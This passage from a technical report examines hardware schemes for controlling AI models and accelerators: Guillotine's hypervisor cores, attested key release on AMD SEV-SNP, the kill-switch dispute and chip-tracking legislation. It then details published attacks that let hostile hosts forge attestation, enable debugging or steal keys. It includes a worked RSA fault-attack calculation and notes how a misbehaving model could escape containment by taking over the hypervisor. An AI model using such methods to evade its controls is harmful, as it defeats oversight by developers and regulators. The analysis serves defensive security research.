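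### Separate cores with a hand on the power

In Guillotine, the server described by Mickens and colleagues, a hypervisor on separate cores approves or refuses each request to the GPU, instead of the GPU checking a licence. A model core writes the request into shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core, which passes the request to the GPU only if it looks reasonable. This comes much closer to Anderson's rule of constant invocation than anything on the example server.

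The hypervisor cores can also pause a model core, read its memory, erase data hidden in its internal caches, or power it down. They can prevent the model from creating new executable code, which is meant to stop it from improving itself. On its own, the hypervisor can tighten the restrictions but not loosen them. If it fails one of its internal checks, the machine restarts in the offline state, with the cables disconnected. Mickens and colleagues want to keep the hypervisor small enough to prove mathematically that it is free of certain errors, as other researchers have done for small operating systems.

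Guillotine is a proposed architecture, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements. It is meant to restrict the model, not the owner, who could move the GPUs to an ordinary server. The design therefore relies on laws that require dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines, backed by in-person inspections. Mickens and colleagues suggest reduced legal liability as an incentive for companies to comply.

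### A guest that holds the keys to the model

SEV-SNP supports a variant that needs no new chip. The developer encrypts the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) before they reach the server and leaves the key with an outside service. The service releases the key only while the permission is valid, and only to a guest virtual machine that has attested itself and its GPUs.

A language model needs its weights decrypted only once per start, however many questions it then answers, so the service has the most control at start-up. To make the permission expire while the model is running, the service can release the key for a fixed period, such as six hours, and rely on the enforcing code to stop work and erase the weights when the period ends. The guest needs to know only how much time has passed, not the date, so the elapsed-time clock on newer AMD processors is enough. If the enforcing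 code starts counting when it requests the key, a host that delays the reply only shortens the time the model can run.

Pausing the guest would make the enforcing code miss its deadline, but it would also stop the GPUs from receiving new work. If SEV-SNP and the GPU's protections hold, the developer can keep control of a model on someone else's server.

Withholding a key doesn't stop the owner from running other software on the same GPUs, such as a model the owner trained or one that anyone can download. Key release therefore controls a particular model, not the accelerator. It suits a developer who fears that a customer will copy or misuse a valuable model, but it does almost nothing to stop a smuggler from training a new one.

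Petrie and Aarne suggest a combination that would close much of this gap. Software protected by a TEE such as SEV-SNP would record how the owner used the accelerators, and the authority would renew their firmware licences only after auditors had seen satisfactory evidence. If an owner spent the month running other software, they would have no acceptable evidence, and the licence check inside each GPU would stop it from running. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on credible records of how a developer trained a model.

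| Where the check runs | What stops without permission | What an owner might try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's existing firmware | All work on that GPU | Keep the old firmware, or defeat secure boot | An update signed by the manufacturer |
| A guarantee processor | Work or data that the processor controls | Detach it, or break into the enclosure | Added parts, or a redesigned accelerator |
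| Blocks across the chip | Essential pieces of the chip's logic | Find a shared flaw, or steal the authority's keys | A new chip |
| Guillotine's hypervisor cores | The model's access to GPUs and networks, and then the power | Move the GPUs to an ordinary server | New processors, and switches on the cables |
| A confidential virtual machine | Use of the encrypted model | Run other software | Hardware already on sale |

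### The dispute over kill switches

A mechanism that can stop a smuggled accelerator can also stop one in a hospital. NVIDIA made this objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), which says that the company's GPUs have no such mechanisms and should not have them. NVIDIA called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and listed medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

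NVIDIA was also under pressure from China. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. NVIDIA denied there was one. The episode showed how a foreign government might respond to a real off-switch under American control, and it gave NVIDIA a strong commercial reason to oppose one.

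Supporters of licensing can partly answer the parking-brake comparison. NVIDIA mainly objects to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas a licensing scheme can be public, and Petrie and Aarne want theirs to be open source so that buyers can check it for backdoors. An expiring licence also requires no remote command that a hacker could send. But the authority can still stop the accelerator by refusing to renew its licence, and a buyer may not care much whether it is stopped that way or by a remote command.

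NVIDIA's historical example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that the US government wanted a way into. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect because a licence check does not need to read anyone's data, but it does illustrate the danger of keeping so much authority in a few keys. Petrie warns that a thief who copied the licensing keys could unlock every chip that trusts them, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable those chips. The second seems worse to me for public safety, since it would harm the people who had obeyed the rules. Petrie proposes backing up the keys in several places, storing them in secure hardware, and using separate keys for different batches of chips.

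Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A thief would then have to steal many keys, and no single country could unlock chips alone. But any bloc of more than a third could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring fewer signatures would make a wrongful shutdown harder but theft easier, so a state worried about American leverage would want a lower threshold than one worried about smuggling.

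The scheme's scope is easier to limit. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a licensing rule could leave out most of the medical and consumer devices on NVIDIA's list. They also warn that a government could use regular reports on who is computing what to suppress legitimate work, and that companies would worry about their trade secrets.

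### From tracking chips to licensing them

Law and commercial products have so far moved towards locating chips rather than stopping them. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers install themselves. According to NVIDIA's developer site, a small program on the host sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud service, which uses attestation to verify the GPUs. The software can show where a GPU is, but TechSpot reports that it cannot disable one or change how it behaves.

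On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the service, which had been optional, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The company has not disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). An operator could presumably remove the reporting program, because it runs on the host. NVIDIA would notice that the reports had stopped, but the GPUs would keep working.

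The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) lists three methods the bill would accept: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the signals could work. A trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply proves much less, because a slow network could also cause it.

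The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, although they never put this in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected on security grounds and noted that the bill would also have officials study further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, replied that a software update to existing security features would add no new hardware vulnerabilities, and that prototypes already run on the H100. That reply is fairly convincing for location checks, but it does not apply to an off-switch, because a software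 error there could stop the chip.

The bill is now close to becoming law. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, although the White House had not endorsed it. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

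A June 2026 text of the measure (House Rules Committee, 2026) would allow the Commerce Department to require a report whenever a tracking mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has been kept from prohibited users. A missing confirmation could then trigger an investigation, but it would not stop the chip from working.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act would require only the tracking. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require operators of advanced processors to have licences and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Chips sold before such a law took effect would keep running without a licence unless they received a firmware update like the one Petrie proposed.

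## Attacks in which the host misleads the AMD Secure Processor

Releasing a model's key only to an attested guest works on servers already on sale, but the key's issuer must be able to trust what the AMD Secure Processor signs. Since October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have published five attacks that make those signatures unreliable. In these attacks, a hostile host interferes with how the Secure Processor reads and writes memory, without breaking AMD's encryption or stealing a signing key. AMD's genuine firmware keeps running and reports no error, but it no longer protects the guest.

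### The network inside the chip

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. This network gives the Secure Processor the highest trust level and the hypervisor the lowest. One part of the network moves data between the cores, memory and devices. The other part, the control network, carries the settings of almost every component on the chip, including those that determine where data goes.

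Memory and devices share one range of addresses, and the interconnect's routing rules determine whether a write to a given address goes to a memory chip or to a device such as a network card. The boot firmware sets many of these rules at each startup, because the motherboard's maker knows what is on the board. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the ETH Zurich group's introduction to these attacks, conventional servers can rely on that configuration because they trust the boot firmware and the hypervisor. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, yet both can still change how the interconnect behaves.

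The Secure Processor is more exposed to such changes than the main cores because it reaches main memory through the kind of gateway that external devices use. If the host changes the settings along that route, a write may disappear or arrive at a different component, and the firmware that issued it may never detect the failure.

This matters more because the Secure Processor keeps important records in ordinary main memory instead of its own. These include the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists the owner of each page, and the encrypted record of each guest's policy and launch measurement. The RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to either. It also protects itself with entries that cover its own pages, so an attacker who corrupts those entries can then rewrite the rest of the table.

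Most of the attacks ultimately target the guest's record, which contains the guest's policy. One bit in the policy permits debugging, which lets the hypervisor ask the Secure Processor to decrypt or change the guest's memory. The hypervisor cannot set the bit directly because the record is encrypted. But the encryption has no built-in check for tampering, and an altered block decrypts to effectively random data, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the bit. The attacker can keep trying until it is set, which takes two attempts on average.

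### Corrupting the ownership table during set-up

The first attack, *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025), targeted the RMP while the Secure Processor was setting it up. The RMP is supposed to block unauthorised writes to its own memory, but it cannot do so until the Secure Processor has filled it in, so something else has to keep the main cores away until then. Schlüter and Shinde found a gap in this temporary protection that let the cores control part of the table's initial contents. They used it to turn on debugging, fake attestation, restore old processor state and inject code into a guest.

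SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes the flaw as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. In conference slides, Schlüter (2025) reported that the attack failed if the cores did not cache the pages involved. He therefore first suspected a fault in how the chip keeps its caches consistent with memory, a weakness that a later attack, Staleus, exploited directly.

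*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) made the set-up writes disappear. The boot firmware normally configures the routing rules for devices and then sends the Secure Processor a request to lock them. The attack modified a motherboard's boot firmware so that it never sent this request. The server still started with SEV-SNP on, because the Secure Processor's firmware did not check that the rules were locked.

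Unlocked device rules are harmful mainly because they also affect the Secure Processor's requests for memory. The network ignores the device rules when the main cores request memory, but it applies them first to requests from the Secure Processor, even though the firmware labels those requests as meant for memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether this was a hardware bug, a deliberate design or the result of a label lost on the way.

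During set-up, the hypervisor could therefore send the RMP writes to an address range that no device handled. The network discarded the writes, but the Secure Processor reported success. The RMP kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, including entries that let the hypervisor edit the table later. The Secure Processor checks against an internal map of memory and devices that the RMP lies in real memory, but the check passed because the map did not reflect the changed rules.

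In 1,006 experiments on an AMD Zen 5 server processor, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds to turn on debugging. They also succeeded every time they tried to forge an attestation report.

Fabricked requires control of the boot firmware. Some motherboards have a separate chip that blocks boot firmware without the board maker's signature, which would hinder the attack. But cloud providers often design their own boards, and SEV-SNP does not interact with that chip, so an issuer of permissions could not rely on an SEV-SNP report to show whether such a check was in place.

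### The Secure Processor as a confused deputy

BreakFAST, published in May 2026, is a confused-deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a more privileged program into using its authority for them. The attack does not require changing the boot firmware.

The hypervisor can move the address ranges at which certain components on the chip respond, but it lacks the privilege to change many of the settings inside those components. Giersfeld and colleagues created a guest and moved one of these ranges so that it overlapped with the guest's memory. They then requested a routine copy into that memory from the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor's checks passed because it recognised the address as memory and the guest allowed the operation, but the write went to the component instead, with the highest privilege on the chip.

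Two such components together gave access to the control network. The researchers used it to switch off the IOMMU's RMP checks on devices. This took 133 milliseconds on average across 1,024 measurements, and an attacker has to do it only once each time the server starts. Any device capable of DMA could then read and write the memory of every confidential guest.

The attack used a graphics card to change the victim's record repeatedly until debugging was on. It succeeded in all 100,000 trials, taking 2.04 attempts and 3.2 milliseconds on average. The slowest trial took 18 attempts and 25 milliseconds. The measurements fit a model in which each attempt has a 50% chance of success well, since about one trial in 131,000 should then need 18 or more attempts.

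The guest is unlikely to notice the attack, because the hypervisor pauses it, reads or alters the targeted data, restores the original record and then resumes it. Giersfeld and colleagues consider this practically undetectable apart from odd delays, which also occur in normal operation.

### Two versions of the same memory

Staleus can make the Secure Processor read outdated data without rerouting anything. The cores of a processor keep recently used data in caches, so the memory chips may hold an older version until a cache writes its copy back. The hardware normally ensures that every component gets the newest version. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) identifies a setting that turns this off for the Secure Processor alone, and the hypervisor can change it at any time.

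The Secure Processor then reads and writes the memory chips directly, while the cores go through their caches, so it may read data that is out of date. Even if it writes correctly, a cache may later overwrite the result with data that the hypervisor prepared before handing over the page.

In one test, this gave a running guest a second record, copied from an earlier guest that had debugging turned on. The method worked every time because the attackers copied a complete record and so didn't depend on the value of a random bit. In another test, they injected code into the guest's kernel.

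Staleus can undo a guest's most recent writes. If one of those writes recorded that a permission was cancelled, the enforcing code will treat the permission as valid again.

Schlüter and Shinde used the same method to discard random numbers that the guest's Linux kernel was sending to a program, so the program was left with whatever its memory had held before. The enforcing code needs random numbers to create the key pair that it ties to its attestation report. If the operator could predict them, it might be able to work out the private key and decrypt the permission, although the researchers did not try this.

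AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw's severity at 4.0 out of 10 and says that practical exploitation requires precise timing, but the researchers report a 100% success rate for turning on debugging. AMD's summary mentions lost guest updates but not the forged record, so the two accounts may partly concern different uses of the flaw. The researchers' working demonstration seems the better guide to what a determined operator could do.

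The search that led to Staleus also showed how hard it would be to find every setting of this kind. On three generations of AMD server processor, Schlüter and Shinde counted between 7.4 and 10.2 million active registers in the control network. Reading or changing an unknown one may crash the whole machine, and a restart takes about five minutes. The network has 4,096 blocks with 262,144 registers each, so in the worst case, where every access causes a crash, a single block would take

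262,144 × 5 minutes ≈ 2.5 years

Testing each of the 32 bits in every register separately would take 80 years. Even without an exhaustive search, the researchers found four more registers that alter how the Secure Processor's memory requests travel. Changing them made the Secure Processor time out, and someone who knows the chip better might be able to turn that into another attack.

### A graphics card in place of main memory

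The most recent attack, Mior, again targets the Secure Processor while it fills in the RMP. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the ETH Zurich team redirected the set-up writes to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. The team believes the Secure Processor reads values back to check that they were stored. A graphics card can pass such a check because it can return the values it received, whereas writes that vanished would fail.

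Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remained uninitialised, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table's protections. The team turned on debugging for a guest that had forbidden it and read and wrote the guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team also gave a malicious guest the measurement of a harmless one.

Mior worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This newer option stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory. The team also says that the flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and to AMD's fix for it, so fixing Fabricked had left a similar route into the RMP open.

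### The accelerator as the attacker's tool

The scheme on the example server uses the processor to control the GPUs, but in BreakFAST and Mior, the host used a GPU it controlled to help break the processor's protection.

The eight B200 GPUs on the example server are assigned to the guest while it runs, so the hypervisor could not easily use them against it. But the operator doesn't need an AI accelerator to attack the guest. Giersfeld and colleagues used a GeForce RTX 3080, which is a gaming card. A network card capable of DMA should also be able to reach guest memory once the IOMMU's checks are off. Mior requires a device that can store and return data, but it takes place while SEV-SNP is starting up, before any confidential guest exists, so the host still controls every card in the machine.

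BreakFAST also removes one of the main forms of isolation that SEV-SNP provides. An issuer who relied on the IOMMU's checks to keep an accelerator out of guest memory would be relying on the host being unable to access the settings that turn those checks on.

Most of the control network's settings are undocumented, and Giersfeld and colleagues thought that some might control dangerous components such as voltage regulators. To avoid damaging the server, they changed only settings that AMD's published code describes. Chen and Oswald's voltage attacks went through the motherboard's management bus. If the control network also reaches the regulators, a hypervisor could perhaps extract keys or destroy the processor without touching the board's management controller. Any such regulator would most likely serve the host's processor, so this route would not give anyone control over the GPUs' power.

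The Secure Processor can configure the entire control network, including the chip's power management, so it already has some of the authority that an added stop command would need. The attackers exploited that same authority. If the processor also had power over accelerators, attackers would gain more by misleading it, unless AMD first separated that power from the processor's routine jobs for the hypervisor.

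None of the five attacks starts inside a guest. A misbehaving AI model on a server with an honest operator would first have to take over the hypervisor and, for Fabricked or Mior, also change the boot firmware. The attacks therefore mainly weaken enforcement against operators.

### What a licensor would wrongly believe

Suppose the operator of the example server prepares an altered guest whose enforcing code ignores expiry dates. The operator first launches the unaltered image and saves the encrypted measurement from that guest's record. It then launches the altered image and replaces that guest's measurement with the saved one. The operator has time to do this because the guest's request for an attestation report passes through the hypervisor, which can delay it.

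The Secure Processor signs the report with its real key. The issuer finds a valid chain of AMD certificates, an acceptable firmware version, its own random number and the digest it expected. NVIDIA's reports also pass, because the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. The issuer concludes that its own code controls the eight GPUs, so it encrypts the permission with a public key that the operator's code supplied.

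A forged report defeats the kind of enforcement SEV-SNP seemed best suited to, releasing a secret only to the right code, because it leads the issuer to send the secret to the wrong code. If the secret is the key to a model, the operator can copy the model and run it without permission from then on.

Turning on debugging achieves the same result without a forged report. The operator launches the unmodified image, lets it produce an accurate attestation report, and then reads the keys from its memory or changes the expiry date. A new report would not reveal the tampering, because it would contain the same launch digest. A monitor at the guest's highest privilege level would probably be no safer than the rest of the guest, because debugging gives access to all of its memory.

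BreakFAST and Staleus run entirely in software, so an operator could include them in the scripts that start its servers. Petrie's point that physical attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips therefore does not apply to them.

The operator would still have trouble faking the firmware version, because the signing key depends on it, and none of these researchers reports doing so. In a May bulletin that covers the BreakFAST flaws, AMD (2026) lists the lowest firmware version that contains each fix, in the format used in attestation reports. An issuer that rejects older versions can keep out operators who rely on known, repaired flaws, but not those who use a flaw that nobody has reported. Until AMD released its firmware fix for Mior in August 2026, a fully updated Zen 5 server would presumably have been vulnerable even though its reports showed the latest firmware version.

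These attacks do not affect licence checks inside the GPU's own firmware, because those checks do not depend on SEV-SNP. But the attacks would undermine the scheme that Petrie and Aarne suggested, which renews firmware licences based on records from a TEE. An operator who could forge attestation could also supply false records of how it had used the accelerators.

### AMD's patches

AMD accepted all of these findings as vulnerabilities, unlike the attacks on the memory bus.

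| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors affected | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Bulletin and fixes in October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Shown on Zen 5 | Fix for a missing check that the routing rules are locked |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and a device capable of DMA | Shown on Zen 4 and 5; AMD also lists a fix for Zen 3 | Fixes from December 2025 |
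| Staleus | Hypervisor | Shown on Zen 4 and 5; no effect found on Zen 3 | Fixes in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 untested | Firmware for the Secure Processor in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

The only AMD CPU generations on NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential containers are Zen 3 and Zen 4, so the example server is exposed to some of these attacks but perhaps not all.

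AMD's severity ratings look low for flaws that defeat the purpose of SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, and SecurityWeek reports 6.0 for RMPocalypse. A flaw scores lower if the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for most software, but a hostile operator already has those rights, so an issuer of permissions should take such flaws more seriously than the scores suggest.

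Installing the patches is also awkward because, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can deploy the fix, yet SEV-SNP treats those providers as possible attackers. An operator that wanted to cheat would learn of the flaw early and could delay the update until the issuer required it.

### Repairs to the design

The researchers also proposed changes that would remove the underlying weaknesses. Only AMD can make most of these changes, so nobody outside the company has been able to test them.

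One proposal applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program uses no more authority than its task requires. The Secure Processor currently uses its highest privilege level even for routine copying on the hypervisor's behalf. If it used a lower level for those jobs, a redirected write would fail, just as it does when the hypervisor attempts it directly. Giersfeld and colleagues caution that this may require new hardware.

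Another defense is to lock the address ranges and routing rules before any untrusted code runs. Malicious boot firmware could still make a memory address overlap with a component before locking, so the Secure Processor would also have to rebuild its map of the machine after the lock and refuse to use any overlapping address. The lock would need to cover undocumented components as well, since public lists of them may be incomplete.

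The network could also send anything the Secure Processor labels as a memory request to memory, regardless of the device rules. This would remove a cause that Fabricked and BreakFAST share, and it would probably stop Mior too. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether AMD could make this change with a firmware update or would need a new generation of processors.

Explicit routing would not stop Staleus, because its requests already go to the right place. For that attack, Schlüter and Shinde recommend preventing the hypervisor from changing the cache setting. Alternatively, the processor could write cached data back to memory and clear it from the caches whenever a page changes owner, as long as no new copies appear while the Secure Processor is using the page. A guest could prevent lost writes by not using the caches, but it would run far more slowly and remain vulnerable to the other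 attacks that use the flaw.

They also recommend, more broadly, that less privileged components never control the data paths of more privileged ones. This would be a much larger change than the patches so far, which fix one setting at a time, but it would address the pattern behind the attacks. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) suggests that the pattern extends beyond the five named attacks. It lists two flaws, both of which AMD rated at a severity of only 1.8. In one, missing checks around RMP set-up could cause the system to misidentify device memory. The other could let the host drop a device's writes to a guest.

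### Intel and Arm

Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, TDX, also treats the boot firmware as untrusted, but it does not depend on a separate secure processor in the same way. Signed Intel modules and low-level code run on the main cores and check that the firmware configured the machine correctly. According to the project page for *Staleus* (2026), that attack does not apply to TDX or to Arm's equivalent, CCA, because neither relies on such a co-processor as its root of trust.

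It is still unclear whether the other attacks have equivalents on Intel TDX or Arm CCA. Intel's chips contain a co-processor, the Management Engine, which has access to many internal connections. Giersfeld and colleagues could not establish whether untrusted software might misdirect it, because Intel publishes too little about how it works. Google's reviewers considered malicious boot firmware in their review of TDX and found no weakness, but they also complained about missing specifications and source code. Giersfeld and colleagues had no commercial Arm CCA processor to test. According to Arm's documents, the whole boot chain will be signed, which should make an attack like Fabricked harder.

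The lack of published attacks on Intel is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. The ETH Zurich team could examine AMD's design partly because AMD has released source code for its boot firmware and the Secure Processor. An issuer who switched to Intel because of the lack of published attacks would be choosing a system that outsiders have found much harder to inspect.

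## Software attacks that take over the enforcing code or steal its keys

The interconnect attacks let a hostile host falsify the records that protect a guest. The host can also disturb the enforcing code while it runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so that a check gives the wrong answer or a key leaks. On one generation of AMD processor, the host can also take over the Secure Processor.

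### Making a check give the wrong answer

The enforcing code on the example server checks whether the permission is valid. An operator who cannot edit that code might still change the result of the check by causing an error at the right moment.

CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on SEV-SNP guests, let the host discard chosen writes while they were still in the processor's cache, so the guest carried on with older values. As with Staleus, the enforcing code might then treat a cancelled permission as valid. AMD fixed the flaw on Zen 3 with a microcode update. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, reports that the attack no longer works on Zen 4 or Zen 5.

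StackWarp, which the CISPA research centre in Germany made public in January 2026, interferes with a program's stack, where the program keeps short-term values and the addresses it must return to. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. AMD's cores offer simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one physical core run two threads at once. Zhang and colleagues found an undocumented setting that the host can change from one thread to shift the stack pointer of a guest running on the other. The guest then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place in its program.

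The researchers found the underlying fault in every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. They tried four attacks, each of which has a counterpart in enforcing code.

| What the host achieved | Result | Counterpart in the enforcing code |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in to a guest without the password | 7 of 10 attempts, each within 8 seconds | The check reports a valid permission without finishing |
| Made an ordinary user look like root | 16 of 20 attempts, each within 8 seconds | The check finishes, but on a false date or allowance |
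| Diverted the kernel to instructions of the attacker's choice | 10 of 10 attempts | The operator controls everything the kernel can reach |
| Recovered a private signing key | 49 of 100 attempts, averaging under 0.1 seconds each | The operator signs messages in the enforcing code's name |

The kernel result is the least direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues measured it on a Ryzen chip that they list as lacking the SEV support a real attack would need. They ran the two login attacks on an EPYC server processor. Failed attempts did not crash the guest, so an operator could keep trying. If each attempt had a 70% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

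The second and third attacks also require the attacker to run an unprivileged program inside the guest. That would be an obstacle for a cloud provider attacking a customer's virtual machine. It is a much smaller obstacle on the example server, where the operator may also supply the AI workload that runs beside the enforcing code.

The signing key leaked because of a well-known weakness in a fast way of computing RSA signatures. RSA uses a public number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The fast method computes the signature in two halves, one for each prime, and combines them. If an error spoils only the half for p, the correct signature S and the faulty signature S′ still leave the same remainder when divided by q. Their difference is therefore a multiple of q, and

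q = greatest common divisor of (S − S′) and N

As an example with small numbers, let N = 143, S = 60 and S′ = 34. The difference between S and S′ is 26, the greatest common divisor of 26 and 143 is 13, and the other prime is 143 / 13 = 11. The calculation is still quick for keys of realistic size, so a single bad signature is enough to steal the key. Enforcing code can block this theft by verifying each signature before sending it, but a host that can also skip checks might skip that one.

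AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp a severity of 3.2 out of 10 because the attacker needs administrator rights and can corrupt only a stack pointer. The four demonstrations show how much damage a corrupted stack pointer can do.

### Unexpected interrupts

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current program and run a handler. The hypervisor legitimately sends interrupts to a guest, for instance when data arrives from the network. Two attacks published in 2024, Heckler and WeSee, abused this ability.

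In Heckler, the host sends an interrupt that the guest's kernel wrongly treats as a request from one of its own programs, and the handler changes values in the guest's registers. WeSee exploits a signal, specific to SEV-SNP, that a guest uses when it needs the hypervisor's help with an instruction. By falsifying the reason for the signal, the host can make the guest's kernel reveal registers, overwrite them or accept injected code. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at ETH Zurich used malicious interrupts to bypass authentication and gain root access on both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

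A program often holds the result of a check in a register just before acting on it, so a well-timed interrupt could turn a refusal into an approval. WeSee is the more serious threat to enforcing code because the code it injects could remove the check.

AMD attributed the problem to Linux's support for SEV-SNP rather than to the processor, and Zhang and colleagues consider both attacks mitigated. Because the launch digest covers the guest's kernel, an issuer of permissions can build an image with a repaired kernel and refuse all others, without waiting for the operator to update anything. Newer EPYC processors can also filter interrupts in hardware.

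The digest does not cover everything the kernel runs, however. The host gives a guest tables that describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, and the launch measurement leaves them out. Takekoshi and colleagues used them to inject code into a guest's kernel, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). An issuer would presumably still receive the expected digest from such a guest. Shen and Qin recommend SEV-SNP's privilege levels as a more fundamental defence against this whole group of attacks, since they can separate sensitive code from the operating system that the host deceives.

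### Reading keys out of the guest

A team from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL* in November 2026. The attack copies secrets but does not change the enforcing code's decisions.

AMD's processors use a short hash of an address to guess where the data sits in a cache, and different addresses can have the same hash. In 2025, researchers showed that such collisions could leak data through small timing differences. *SKYFALL* later showed that the hash also applies to addresses that only privileged instructions and the processor's internals use, and that AMD's earlier fixes left gaps there. When the hypervisor makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

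The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a guest's saved registers and a disk-encryption key. The team had altered the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the test easier than a real theft. But a hypervisor can run a guest one instruction at a time using a technique called SEV-Step, and could in principle keep stepping until the key appeared in the registers. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of stepping to time some of their attacks.

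Enforcing code cannot easily keep its keys out of the registers, because it has to load them there to use them. An operator who copied the key to an hour's training data could use that data without the enforcing code's approval. An operator who copied the private key tied to the attestation report could also read whatever the issuer encrypted with the matching public key. The damage is limited if the enforcing code creates a new key pair for every report and the issuer releases only a little at a time. The damage would be much harder to contain if the stolen key protected a complete model.

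AMD's usual advice on side channels is to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret. This helps prevent an attacker from inferring a key from those patterns, but does not help if the attacker can read the key from a register. AMD issued microcode for SKYFALL in August 2026 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November. SKYFALL also exposed decrypted microcode patches, which could help other researchers or attackers look for flaws in microcode.

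### Changing what an instruction does

AMD distributes updates to microcode, the built-in code that runs the cores, and the processor is supposed to load only updates that AMD has signed.

In February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in this check that allowed a host administrator to load microcode AMD had not written. The enforcing code could then be correct and have the expected launch digest, while the processor executed its instructions differently. For instance, a comparison between the expiry date and the current date might always give the result that favours the operator.

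AMD rated this flaw 7.2 out of 10, well above StackWarp. It first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, then added Zen 5 in April 2025. Google had reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD fixed it that December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). The companies kept the flaw secret for about seven more weeks so that AMD's customers could install the fix.

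The fix required new microcode. Some platforms also needed new Secure Processor firmware so that a guest's attestation report would show whether the microcode was installed. In August 2025, AMD (2025) listed another flaw that could let an administrator load malicious microcode, because the processor did not clean up properly while loading a patch.

### Running code on the Secure Processor

In all the attacks described so far, AMD's own firmware still controls the Secure Processor. Shen and Qin, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used software alone to replace that firmware on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

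Shen and Qin began with a flaw in how Milan's Secure Processor decrypts its firmware. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in 2021 without giving technical details, and nobody had publicly shown whether an attacker could use it. In a first stage they called MilanLaunchy, Shen and Qin reconstructed the flaw from old firmware and ran their own code on the Secure Processor while the server's main cores started Linux as usual. An attacker must write old firmware to the motherboard's flash chip, which Shen and Qin did through the BMC without opening the case. SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that a hostile operator can do this.

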